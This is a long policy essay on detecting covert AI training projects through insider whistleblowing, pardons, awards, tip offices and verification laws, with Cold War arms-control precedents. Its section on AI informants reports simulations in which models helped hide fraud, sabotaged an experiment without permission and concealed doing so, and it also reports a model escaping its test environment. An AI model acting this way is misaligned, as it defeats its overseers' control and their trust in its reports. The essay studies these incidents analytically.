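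Both formulas assume that each insider decides independently whether to talk. Grimes keeps this assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The assumption is unrealistic for a covert AI project. Managers would choose staff they expected to keep quiet, and those staff would share an employer and often a view of whether the project was justified.

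Shared loyalty makes a leak less likely even if the average person is just as willing to talk. Suppose half of all 300-person projects have loyal staff, each with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of reporting, and the other half have discontented staff, each with a 1.9 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent. But the loyal projects have a 26 percent chance of a report within a year and the discontented ones nearly 100 percent, so the average chance of a report is 63 percent, well below the 95 percent expected if every person had an independent 1 percent chance. The projects still secret after a year are mostly the loyal ones, so another year is less likely to expose them.

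The whistleblower cases studied by Beri and Baker fit the idea that some organisations leak more than others. At least two-thirds of the 30 cases involved an organisation that had already faced whistleblowing. However, most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, so we would expect repeated reports from them anyway.

Managers can also limit what each person knows. An engineer who improves the training software might never learn how many chips the final run will use, and a data-center operator might think the run belongs to an ordinary customer. As Dentith notes, people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. If only 30 of the 300 people on a project understand that it breaks the rules, the chance that someone reports it within a year falls from 95 to 26 percent.

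At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This suggests that people who see only part of it seldom report it, or at least that their reports seldom become famous.

To use such fragments, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier let employees privately check the parts of their employer's declarations that relate to their own work. An engineer who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a training run used twice as many chips as declared. But they concede that this might fail too if a determined developer or state divided up the work thoroughly enough and chose sufficiently loyal staff.

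Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's observation that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret just long enough to achieve their purpose. The wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 of Beri and Baker's cases where it was continuous and had a known end date. A covert training run might need far less time.

### Fewer people, more automation

The contributor lists come from a time when people did most of the research. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as increasingly working as autonomous research agents that write code and run experiments with little human direction. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that this trend could weaken every detection method that relies on staff.

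As a rough calculation, suppose a covert project has 300 insiders, 250 of them researchers and engineers. If AI agents take over nine-tenths of that group's jobs, 75 insiders are left, and with p at 1 percent, the chance of a report within a year drops from 95 to 53 percent. If the agents also work fast enough to finish in six months, the chance of a report before then is 31 percent, just below the one in three needed to deter even the $10 billion project.

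Some human roles would probably remain after automation. Baker and colleagues expect that people may still lead the organisation, build and maintain data centers, and oversee AI systems in use. Chip and power suppliers would also have staff. But leaders have the most to lose from exposure, and a maintenance worker may not know what the machines are being used for. Automation mainly removes the engineers who understand the project but did not decide to start it.

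The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI takes over research, the remaining employees may also lose the detailed knowledge of daily operations they would need to recognise misconduct.

The hardest case for a verifier is probably a small team that uses research agents in a known data center and disguises the work as something lawful. Such a team needs no new building or unusual chip order. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross similarly concludes that, for conspiracies in general, the argument that someone would have talked cannot rule out a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else.

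### Could the AI systems report it?

If AI agents replace engineers, the agents might also take over the engineers' role as informants. Baker and colleagues suggest that a restraint agreement could require developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, within a system that verifies their reports and guards against false ones.

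AI agents would often have good evidence. *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives the example of an agent that is improving a company's training software and finds that an outside account has access to unreleased models. The agent traces this access to the employee who gave it the task, and reports it through an internal channel without telling the employee. In a covert project, an agent with similar access might see the size of a training run and the instructions to conceal it.

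Current models sometimes report wrongdoing without being told to, but not consistently. Lynch and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing the company. The founder had moved $35,000 to a personal account and wanted to send investors notices saying that $180,000 was left to distribute. In one run, the model sent the misleading notices and later deleted the transfer from the company's records at the founder's request. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the company's lawyer, and later warned investors even though the founder had told it to stop.

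*Why did my model do that?* describes similar variation in a test where a model was asked to improve an email to investors in a Myanmar-based company. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to watch and target the population. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes improved the email as asked and said nothing.

A separate simulation by Lynch and colleagues is closer to a covert AI project. In it, an AI model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to a planned experiment on ethical grounds. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. In many runs, the model blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. An agent that objects to a project may therefore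 sabotage it or tell the people running it, and neither informs a verifier.

All these scenarios are artificial. Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking behaviour, and some models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The results show that models can recognise wrongdoing and act on it, but not how often they would do so in real use.

AI agents may also make wrongdoing easier. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from AI agents than from humans, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. Replacing an engineer with an agent may therefore remove both a possible informant and someone who might have refused to take part.

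AI agents may also send false reports because they lack context that a human employee would have, such as a conversation in which the verifier approved an unusual experiment. If a million agents worked on lawful projects, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a mistaken report in a year, the verifier would receive about 1,000 false reports that year. *AIs as Whistleblowers* adds that someone could plant evidence to mislead the people who review reports or to damage a colleague. It recommends acting cautiously on AI reports until researchers have measured how reliable they are.

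The greatest weakness of relying on AI models as informants is that the offender controls them. A company can put a model through hundreds of simulated violations, see when it reports them, and retrain it until it stops, whereas it can't find out in advance which of its engineers will talk. It can also restrict what the model sees and cut off its access to the outside world. Ten thousand copies of one AI model share the same training and are likely to behave alike, so in the leak model they are closer to one insider than to 10,000.

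Companies already have reasons to discourage AI models from whistleblowing. In its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, Anthropic calls the model's whistleblowing "unintended behavior" and advises against using the model where it has powerful tools and might see apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. Ordinary customers would not want an assistant that might send confidential files to strangers on a mistaken suspicion. Developers are therefore unlikely to build dependable AI informants unless the law requires it.

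Baker and colleagues point out that if the law required the reporting behaviour, somebody at a cheating developer would have to remove it or decide not to build it in, and that person could become an informant. But this work might need only a few trusted engineers. If four people were involved and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting within a year, they would add only about 4 percentage points to the chance of exposure.

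## How would a scheme aimed at AI companies work, and which parts exist already?

Because a developer can retrain its AI models to withhold information, a verifier would have to rely mainly on people. Several laws and bills protect people who report AI companies, and one bill would pay those who report chip smuggling, but none pardons a participant who confesses.

### What the law offers now

The most generous protection, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it in the US Senate in May 2025, and it went to the committee that handles labor. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, think the amendment gives the proposal its best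 chance of reaching a vote.

The Senate bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a worker for reporting a problem to a regulator, to Congress or to a manager. The report could concern a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Former staff and paid contractors would have the same protection, which would apply to anyone who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they turned out to be mistaken.

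A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department took longer than 180 days to decide. A worker who won would get their job back, along with damages, legal costs and double their lost wages. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

The danger clause matters today because much of the conduct that worries AI employees is legal. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had warned the government beforehand might have had no protection, because a risky test isn't necessarily illegal. If Congress wrote a restraint agreement into federal law, a secret breach would be illegal and the danger clause would matter less. But if the agreement were only a promise among companies, an employee would have to argue that breaking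 it was dangerous in order to be protected.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June, copies most of this protection. The draft's definition of a violation covers only breaches of federal law, although a cross-reference to the rules for government employees may extend protection to some reports of danger.

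In July the two representatives turned the core of their draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but left out the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, finds the omission odd because the bill would also set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report safety incidents. An employee who used the channel could be fired for it. Trahan announced an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but the full text had not yet been released. In October, Trahan and two colleagues also introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

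California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects warnings about dangers only if those dangers could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who ran a forbidden training job might therefore have to rely on the state's general law on reporting illegal conduct. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the state laws that the July version of the FRONTIER Act aims to displace, at least on transparency, audits and incident reports.

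The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Starting in August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive also covers the staff of contractors and suppliers, which could be useful for exposing a covert project with many outside helpers.

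The proposal that would pay informants, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, concerns hardware. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. It would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines the Commerce Department collects for illegal exports of advanced chips, and would protect them from retaliation.

| Law or bill | Stage | Protects? | Pays? | Pardons? | Would it cover a secret breach of a pause? |
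|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senate bill | Yes | No | No | Yes if the pause is federal law; otherwise only as a danger |
| Great American AI Act | House draft | Yes | No | No | Yes if the pause is federal law |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | House bill | No | No | No | Its channel might receive the report |
| SB 53 | In force | Some staff | No | No | Only if the breach also creates a catastrophic risk or breaks SB 53's own rules |
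| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Yes | No | No | Only if the breach also violates the AI Act |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Senate bill | Yes | Yes | No | Only if someone exported chips illegally |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a punishment that a pardon could waive. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

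Such an order would also bind anyone who knew about it and worked with the developer to break it. A cloud provider that knowingly hosted the suspended work would share the guilt, so it would have a reason to want a pardon. But confessing would not reduce the penalties, and each order would apply to one developer that the Secretary considers dangerous, which is much narrower than an industry-wide pause. A large developer that built a frontier model without registering would face penalties of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial next to the cost of training one.

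### Building the missing scheme

If Congress passed a pause law and wanted insiders to expose anyone who broke it, the law would first need to define an offence that an engineer can recognise. Both House texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications. A restraint agreement could forbid any training run above a similar limit without a permit.

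It should also be a crime to hide computing work from the verifier, to give false figures for it, or to split a run so that each part stays under the limit. Staff may not know whether a particular run is forbidden, but they can tell when a manager asks them to keep it out of the logs. People who knowingly took part would face prison, and suppliers who knowingly helped would face fines.

The first company to contact the verifier about a covert project would receive a **marker**, as in the American cartel program, but it would have much less time to complete its confession, because a training run would continue while its lawyers investigated. The company might have 72 hours to stop its part of the work, preserve the records and let inspectors in. (The FRONTIER Act would give developers the same 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.)

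A company that confessed would escape fines and prosecution, but it would have to surrender the model and any research results. Otherwise, a developer could train a forbidden model, confess and keep its lead.

Individuals need a pardon that doesn't depend on what their employer does. It could be open to every junior employee who comes forward promptly, because the verifier may need several witnesses to understand a large project. Senior managers could compete for a single pardon. They have the power to stop the work, so it makes sense to keep each of them worried that another will report first.

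Canary's commentary describes a partial precedent in aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline. This leniency has given investigators information that people would otherwise hide out of fear. But near misses are mostly accidents, and the public may find it harder to accept a pardon for someone who deliberately broke a pause by running a covert project.

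People who did nothing wrong, such as a power engineer or a chip seller's accountant, would receive an **award** instead. To encourage early reports, the award could be $100 million for exposing the project before training begins, $50 million during training and $20 million once the model exists.

Awards would work less well for supplier companies. If a cloud provider expects to earn $500 million from a forbidden customer, an award of $100 million is too small to persuade it to report that customer. The provider would have a stronger reason to report if the law required it to, and if it had to forfeit everything it earned from the project when it didn't. Its employees could still collect the award if the provider failed to report.

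Someone then has to check the tips. The office that the FRONTIER Act creates would receive incident reports, but according to Canary's commentary it could not issue subpoenas or demand documents. The commentary contrasts this with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports and a separate agency that can compel evidence investigates crashes. The office may also be short of money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the agency it put in charge, whereas the July bill does little more than define the post of the official who would run the system.

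A **tip office** for a pause would need the power to obtain a company's computing logs within a day, send engineers to a data center within a week, and suspend the work while they check. Part of this is already in the FRONTIER Act, which would allow a provisional suspension without advance notice when the danger is too urgent to wait. A restraint agreement could let officials use the same procedure on good evidence of a breach, without having to show that a catastrophe was near.

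The bill would also require the largest developers, about five companies by Canary's count, to hire licensed outside verifiers with access to their staff and unredacted records. These verifiers could check some tips faster than government inspectors new to the company. But each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so the office would still need inspectors the developer doesn't pay.

The last part is a **fund** that can pay informants even when no court has collected a fine. If ten developers each contributed $50 million a year, the fund could pay five $100 million awards each year, though it would probably need to pay far fewer. It would pay once inspectors confirmed a breach, even if the company later went bankrupt or settled.

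### One engineer's choice

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has learned about a covert project but hasn't worked on it. As before, R is the award and q the chance of receiving it. The cost of reporting now has two parts: S, the value of staying silent (here, the shares that the engineer would lose by reporting), and C, the cost of retaliation, including lost pay and legal bills. (S stood for the sanction earlier.) An engineer who cares only about money reports if

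qR > S + C.

In this invented example, the engineer owns $20 million in company shares and would lose another $5 million through retaliation, so S + C is $25 million. The company faces a sanction of $1 billion, roughly what it would owe under the FRONTIER Act for breaking an order for 100 days. An award of 10 percent would be $100 million, and one of 30 percent would be $300 million.

| Chance of payment (q) | Expected value of a $100 million award | Expected value of a $300 million award |
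|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million: reports | $150 million: reports |
| 30% | $30 million: reports | $90 million: reports |
| 20% | $20 million: stays silent | $60 million: reports |
| 10% | $10 million: stays silent | $30 million: reports |
| 5% | $5 million: stays silent | $15 million: stays silent |

The smaller award fails to persuade this engineer if q is below 25 percent, and the larger one fails if q is below about 8 percent. At the SEC's recent odds of about one in seven, $100 million would not be enough.

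q can easily be small because five things have to go right. Someone has to read the tip in time, inspectors have to get in, they have to find proof, a court has to impose a fine, and the company has to pay it. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, q is only 17 percent. A fund that pays as soon as inspectors find proof removes the last two steps and raises q to 34 percent, which is high enough for a $100 million reward to make the engineer report.

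Most of what the engineer could lose by reporting is company shares. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. Sayidali and colleagues warn that the current bills don't make clear whether taking back an employee's shares counts as illegal retaliation. A court might also decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value. They recommend adding one sentence to the bills to settle the matter.

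In the example, that sentence could greatly reduce the award needed. Suppose the engineer could keep the shares, but news of the covert project cut their price by a quarter. S would then fall from $20 million to $5 million, and the engineer would report for a $100 million award if q were above 10 percent. Without the rule, the award would have to be $250 million to give the same threshold.

A pardon can matter even more to someone who took part. Suppose the engineer did work on the project and considers a conviction as bad as losing $50 million. If there is a 40 percent chance that someone else exposes the project, staying silent is worth

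0.6 × $20 million − 0.4 × $50 million = −$8 million.

Without an award, confessing under a pardon is worth −$5 million to the engineer, who gives up the shares and loses $5 million through retaliation. Confessing is still better than silence once the chance of exposure by someone else passes about 36 percent. If that chance is only 10 percent, silence is worth $13 million, and the engineer needs an expected award of more than $18 million on top of the pardon. As with cartels, the pardon works best when people already fear exposure.

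### When the prize is larger than any fine

A $1 billion fine looks large to an engineer, but a company that expects to gain $100 billion would be deterred only if the chance of exposure in time were above 99 percent. The engineer's shares could also gain value if the project succeeded. If there were an even chance that they would triple in value, S would rise to $40 million, and the engineer would need a 45 percent chance of receiving the $100 million award.

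One answer is to add penalties other than fines. If the verifier could also confiscate $50 billion worth of chips and data centers, the chance of exposure needed to deter the company would fall from 99 to about 66 percent. Prison could deter the people who make the decision, because they personally gain much less than the company does. An executive who owns 0.1 percent of the company would gain $100 million from a $100 billion project, and might not risk ten years in prison for that.

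Confiscation also discourages a company and an employee from staging a violation to share the award. If the verifier takes the model and its results, the company still owes a $1 billion sanction, while the employee receives only $100 million.

Another answer is to make someone else guarantee the fine. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed *fine-insured bounties* as a general way to enforce the law. People would have to carry insurance that covers any fine they incur, and the fine would go to whoever proves the offence. In a version for AI, a developer might need an insurer to guarantee a fine of $50 billion before it could buy large numbers of chips.

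The insurer would then have a strong reason to watch the developer. If it estimated a 1 percent chance of a violation each year, it would have to charge at least $500 million a year to break even, and at 5 percent it would have to charge at least $2.5 billion. A developer that let the insurer's inspectors in could get a lower premium, so a private company would do part of the verifier's work.

However, few insurers could afford to pay $50 billion, and courts are often reluctant to let insurance cover deliberate crimes. Giving the whole fine to the informant would also be dangerous, because a developer could arrange its own exposure, let the insurer pay, and split the $50 billion with the informant. A restraint agreement could avoid this by capping the award at, say, $100 million, keeping the rest for the public, and letting the insurer recover its losses from the developer. Insurance might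 then be a good way to pay for inspections, but it could not by itself make a $100 billion prize unattractive.

### Paying before the race is over

Financial informants often wait years for their awards, while a covert AI project could succeed within months. The verifier can stop the project long before paying the informant, so the delay need not ruin the scheme, but it does make the award less attractive. If $1.20 next year is worth $1 today to the engineer, then $100 million in five years is worth about $40 million now. A 50 percent chance of payment reduces the expected value to $20 million, which is too little to persuade the engineer to report.

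Paying part of the award early would help. Suppose the fund paid $20 million as soon as inspectors confirmed the breach and the other $80 million after five years. The total would be worth about $52 million today, and with the same 50 percent chance of payment, its expected value would be $26 million, just enough to make the engineer report. The Justice Department provided a precedent in October, when it announced up-front awards for certain fraud cases.

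An early payment could occasionally go to the wrong person, because inspectors make mistakes and courts would reject some findings. The fund should probably accept this, because if it demanded repayment whenever a prosecution failed, informants would again face the risk that early payment was meant to remove. It could demand repayment only from people who had lied.

Some engineers expect AI to change the economy so much within five years that they can't predict what money will be worth. They may care more about getting a new job, legal help and continued health insurance in the first month after they report. These cost far less than $100 million, and the verifier could offer them to anyone with a credible tip before finishing its inspection.

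### A company with nobody to race

A marker could still be useful when a single developer hides a project, if the developer's board discovers that a few executives started the project without permission. The board would then have to hurry to confess before an employee did.

In most cases, though, the pressure would have to come from individuals. Unlike the members of a cartel, they own shares in the same company, so they all gain if the project succeeds and none of them gains by cheating the others. The company could also pay them to stay quiet.

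However, the company would have to pay everyone who knew the secret, because the verifier needs to persuade only one of them to report. In the example, a $100 million award with a 50 percent chance of payment has an expected value of $50 million, and reporting costs the engineer $25 million. The company would therefore have to offer that engineer about $25 million more to stay silent. This would cost $7.5 billion if 300 people knew the secret, but only $500 million if 20 did, which a company pursuing a $100 billion prize might gladly spend.

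The company could spend less up front by promising staff shares that become valuable only if the project succeeds. This would give staff more reason to want the project to succeed, although unusually large grants to a small group would be a useful clue for an auditor. A company that relied on AI agents for most of the work could keep the group small enough to pay generously, so awards would be much less effective where they were most needed.

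Suppliers may then be the better target. A small research team still needs computing power, and the people who provide it usually own no shares in the developer. A technician at an outside data center might have an S of zero and a C of $2 million, and would report for a $20 million award if q were above 10 percent. The verifier could reach such people cheaply if they knew what a suspicious training run looked like. A developer that used its own data center would avoid this risk but would have to trust its own technicians.

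### Knowing what is forbidden

A breach of a research limit is harder for an engineer to recognize than a breach of a computing cap, because whether the work is allowed could depend on how the company plans to use a new training method or on a permit the engineer has never seen. Engineers who are unsure may keep quiet, and those who want the award may report every ambitious experiment.

The law could protect anyone who reasonably believes a breach has occurred, as the Senate bill does, but pay an award only if one has. An engineer who mistakenly reported a lawful experiment would keep their job but receive no award. SB 53's threshold would be a poor model, because an engineer who finds a hidden training run can't easily show that it might kill or injure more than 50 people.

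The tip office could also answer questions before anyone makes an accusation. An engineer might describe an experiment anonymously, without naming the company, and learn within a few days whether the rules forbid it. Companies could ask for similar rulings and rely on the answers. This would take skilled staff, and a developer might use the questions to look for loopholes. But that would be better than looking for them in secret, because the verifier could see the developer's written questions.

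Some limits will still be vague. Rules against concealment partly help, because an engineer who can't judge the research may still notice a false entry in the company's declaration to the verifier. They help less if the company declares the work but describes it as harmless. The verifier then needs a researcher's opinion as well as a technician's evidence, and the researcher may honestly disagree with colleagues about whether the work breaks the limit.

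### Protecting trade secrets

Evidence of a covert project may include code, research plans or a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If an informant copied the weights to prove that the model existed, a thief could steal the copy and run the model, so the scheme could help spread the technology it was meant to control.

The verifier rarely needs a copy of the model's weights. Computing logs, chip orders, electricity bills and messages about concealment can justify an inspection, and inspectors can examine the model where it is. The scheme could refuse awards to anyone who removed weights and give informants a secure way to submit smaller files. It should also forbid the verifier from passing technical details to other developers. Otherwise, a developer might encourage its employees to apply for jobs at a rival and look for something to report.

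Companies also use confidentiality agreements to discourage reports. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues list these agreements and the lack of protection for unpaid outside testers among the gaps in the current bills.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore send the logs of a forbidden training run to an American tip office without losing a trade-secret lawsuit. But the officials must be federal, state or local, so an engineer who sent the same logs to an international inspector would need the restraint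 agreement to extend the immunity.

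## What did arms-control thinkers propose when they asked citizens to report on their governments?

In the late 1950s, arms-control thinkers proposed treaties that would legally protect citizens and workers who told international inspectors that their own governments were secretly making forbidden weapons. The idea became known as "inspection by the people", and later as *societal verification*.

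Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, trace the idea of citizens reporting on their governments to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb. The idea's main advocates in the 1950s were Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum on it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University.

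### Asking the people who know

In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major enemy. Each missile took about 200 person-years of work, so the force would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Inspectors could watch the factories and specialised machine tools needed, but they would have trouble finding missiles that a government had hidden before inspections began. Two of Melman's colleagues tried to reconstruct a factory's past output from its records, but the likely error was too large to expose a secret stockpile.

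But the people who had built and hidden the missiles would still know about them, and a single defector could reveal the whole effort. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes looking for violations "in people, not in places".

Melman wanted disarmament treaties to make reporting a legal duty. Inspectors would get radio time and newspaper space to explain the treaty and list suspicious signs, such as unusually precise machining or a university workshop that made military parts. They would also protect informants, if necessary by helping them leave the country.

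Bohn's proposal, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) quotes in *Societal Verification*, went further. It would require every government to make it a crime to break the treaty or to keep a known violation secret from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicise this law, and failing to do so would be a major violation. Bohn also favoured financial rewards.

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned the idea into legal text in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise an informant "directly or indirectly".

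These protections cover the act of reporting, but they don't clearly pardon an engineer who helped build the weapons. Bohn's law could make that engineer's position worse, because someone who has kept quiet for a year has already committed the crime of not reporting and would have to confess to it to report now. A duty to report therefore works better with leniency for people who report late.

### Szilard's million dollars

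Szilard worked out the most detailed reward scheme in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a satirical story set in the future. In it, American and Russian scientists meet in Vienna to discuss disarmament. The Americans complain that even an unlimited number of foreign inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden bombs if Russia's own scientists and engineers helped hide them.

A Russian scientist suggests that the head of the Soviet government go on radio and television to explain why the country wants the treaty to last. The leader would blame any secret violation on overzealous subordinates and tell citizens they had a patriotic duty to report it. The Russian government would also pay the informant $1 million, roughly $11 million in today's money.

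The scheme works as follows:

1. The informant walks into an office of the International Control Commission, with his or her whole family, and makes a statement. Every Russian city has at least one such office.
2. If the Commission decides that the information reveals a violation, the government must deposit the $1 million with it at once. The government can get the money back only by proving that the information was wrong.
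3. The informant may take the family and the money abroad. An informant who stays in Russia receives the money in instalments, and has to report to the Commission every six months to show that he or she has not been arrested or shot.
4. Arresting or shooting an informant is another violation of the treaty, and anyone who reports it earns another $1 million.

The Americans in the story like the plan and want to copy it, provided that the Treasury makes the reward tax-free. (The top rate of American income tax was 91 percent when Szilard wrote.)

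Szilard's scheme avoids two weaknesses of modern reward programs. The informant doesn't have to wait for a court to impose a fine, and the Commission holds the money, so the government can't easily withhold it. But the government still has to make the deposit. A government deceived by its subordinates might pay willingly, while one that had ordered the violation would be paying for its own exposure and would probably refuse. Other countries could take a refusal as some evidence that the government was involved.

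Some of the Russian characters in the story warn that the plan suits only a world with almost no weapons left, because as long as countries keep some mobile rockets for defence, an informant could give away their locations. A later proposal is for international inspectors to travel with every permitted rocket, so that citizens can recognise an illegal one by the absence of inspectors. Governments would also be allowed to check what informants were passing on. This might protect the rockets, but it would show governments who was informing on them.

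Some of the Americans doubt that their own government would respond to a serious violation, because its only option would be to abandon the whole treaty. The conference therefore suggests letting a few powers withdraw partially, by returning to a higher level of arms set in advance. Szilard saw that a million-dollar report is worth little if the country receiving it has no proportionate way to respond.

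### Portnoy's four requirements

Bansak (2012) writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that interest in citizen reporting faded later in the 1960s, as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites gave governments another way to check on each other. Portnoy (1971) returned to the idea in *Arms Control Procedure* while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. He thought citizen reporting needed four things: enough people willing to report, a safe way for them to reach the authority, a good chance that they would learn of a violation and recognise it, and an authority able to tell whether a report was true.

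Portnoy expected citizens' willingness to report to be the hardest thing to secure, and he doubted that rewards would help much. If a hostile government opposed the payment, it would be difficult to deliver the money or protect the informant's right to leave. A legal duty to report might also fail, because a citizen whose government had signed the treaty but was secretly breaking it would face contradictory policies, and people in that position tend to do nothing. He put more faith in persuading people that the treaty was good for them and their country.

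Bohn had suggested that citizens could report safely through telephone offices able to take anonymous calls despite wiretapping, and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wanted to give every household a free radio transmitter tuned to the authority's wavelength. Portnoy thought such schemes intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary. He preferred the ordinary post, with a safeguard from Melman. The authority would constantly send itself test letters from all over the country, and if one failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering, the authority would have evidence of cheating.

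Test letters are good at exposing a government that blocks the mail. If the government stopped one letter in 20 at random, the chance that 100 test letters would all get through would be 0.6 percent. Test letters are less useful against a government that opens letters skilfully, reads them and sends them on. Melman hoped that special inks, papers and adhesives would reveal that letters had been opened, but by then the police might already know who had written.

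How many people would know of a violation depended on how many weapons the treaty allowed. Under a treaty that left each side with more than 1,500 missile launchers, a country would have to build so many extra weapons to gain an advantage that thousands of people would know. Under a total ban, a small group of scientists and politicians could cheat with three or four warheads that fit in suitcases. A limit on AI raises the same problem, because the lower the permitted level of computing, the smaller a project can be and still break the rule.

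Even the people building the weapons might not recognise a violation. Melman had noticed that workers in American industry often made parts without knowing what they were for. Portnoy expected the problem to be worse in the Soviet Union, and suggested that the authority advertise the warning signs in technical journals.

His fourth requirement was a way to deal with false reports, which could come from honest mistakes or from a government trying to bury the authority in paperwork. He took his model from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment, and only about 18 cases, or one in 250 applications, went on to a higher body. Portnoy proposed three similar steps for arms control:

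1. The authority passes each report to a rival of the accused country, which compares it with satellite photographs and other intelligence and drops most reports.
2. If the rival is still seriously concerned, the accused country has to explain itself. It may hand over documents or, if necessary, allow an inspection.
3. If it can't show that it has kept the treaty, and won't correct the violation, it faces sanctions.

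This screening requires few new resources, because the rival already has satellites and spies. But it also gives the rival an excuse to demand inspections that it can use for espionage. Portnoy recognised this, so he wanted citizens' reports to play only a supporting part at first. The danger to the informant seems just as serious, because someone who writes to a neutral inspector can claim to be serving the treaty, but will look much more like a spy once a foreign power has the letter.

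Portnoy suggested trying the system on a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could detect tests of these missiles but could not show how many warheads a deployed missile carried, which someone who had worked on it could report. Similarly, a satellite can photograph a data center but not the work its chips are doing, which insiders would know about.

It was unclear whether any closed state would accept such a system. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors. Khrushchev replied, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time." Portnoy thought a formal proposal might be the only accurate way to find out how governments would respond.

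### Would people really report?

In March 1958 pollsters put the idea to 3,629 people in six countries. The sociologist William Evan, who designed the poll for Melman's book, asked whether they favoured a worldwide body to make sure no nation made nuclear bombs and missiles, whether it should be everyone's duty to report secret attempts to make them, and whether they would report such an attempt themselves.

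| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

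At least half the respondents in every country said they would report. However, Portnoy found a serious flaw in the last question, which asked what people would do if they knew "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. It is unclear how many respondents thought "someone" could mean their own government.

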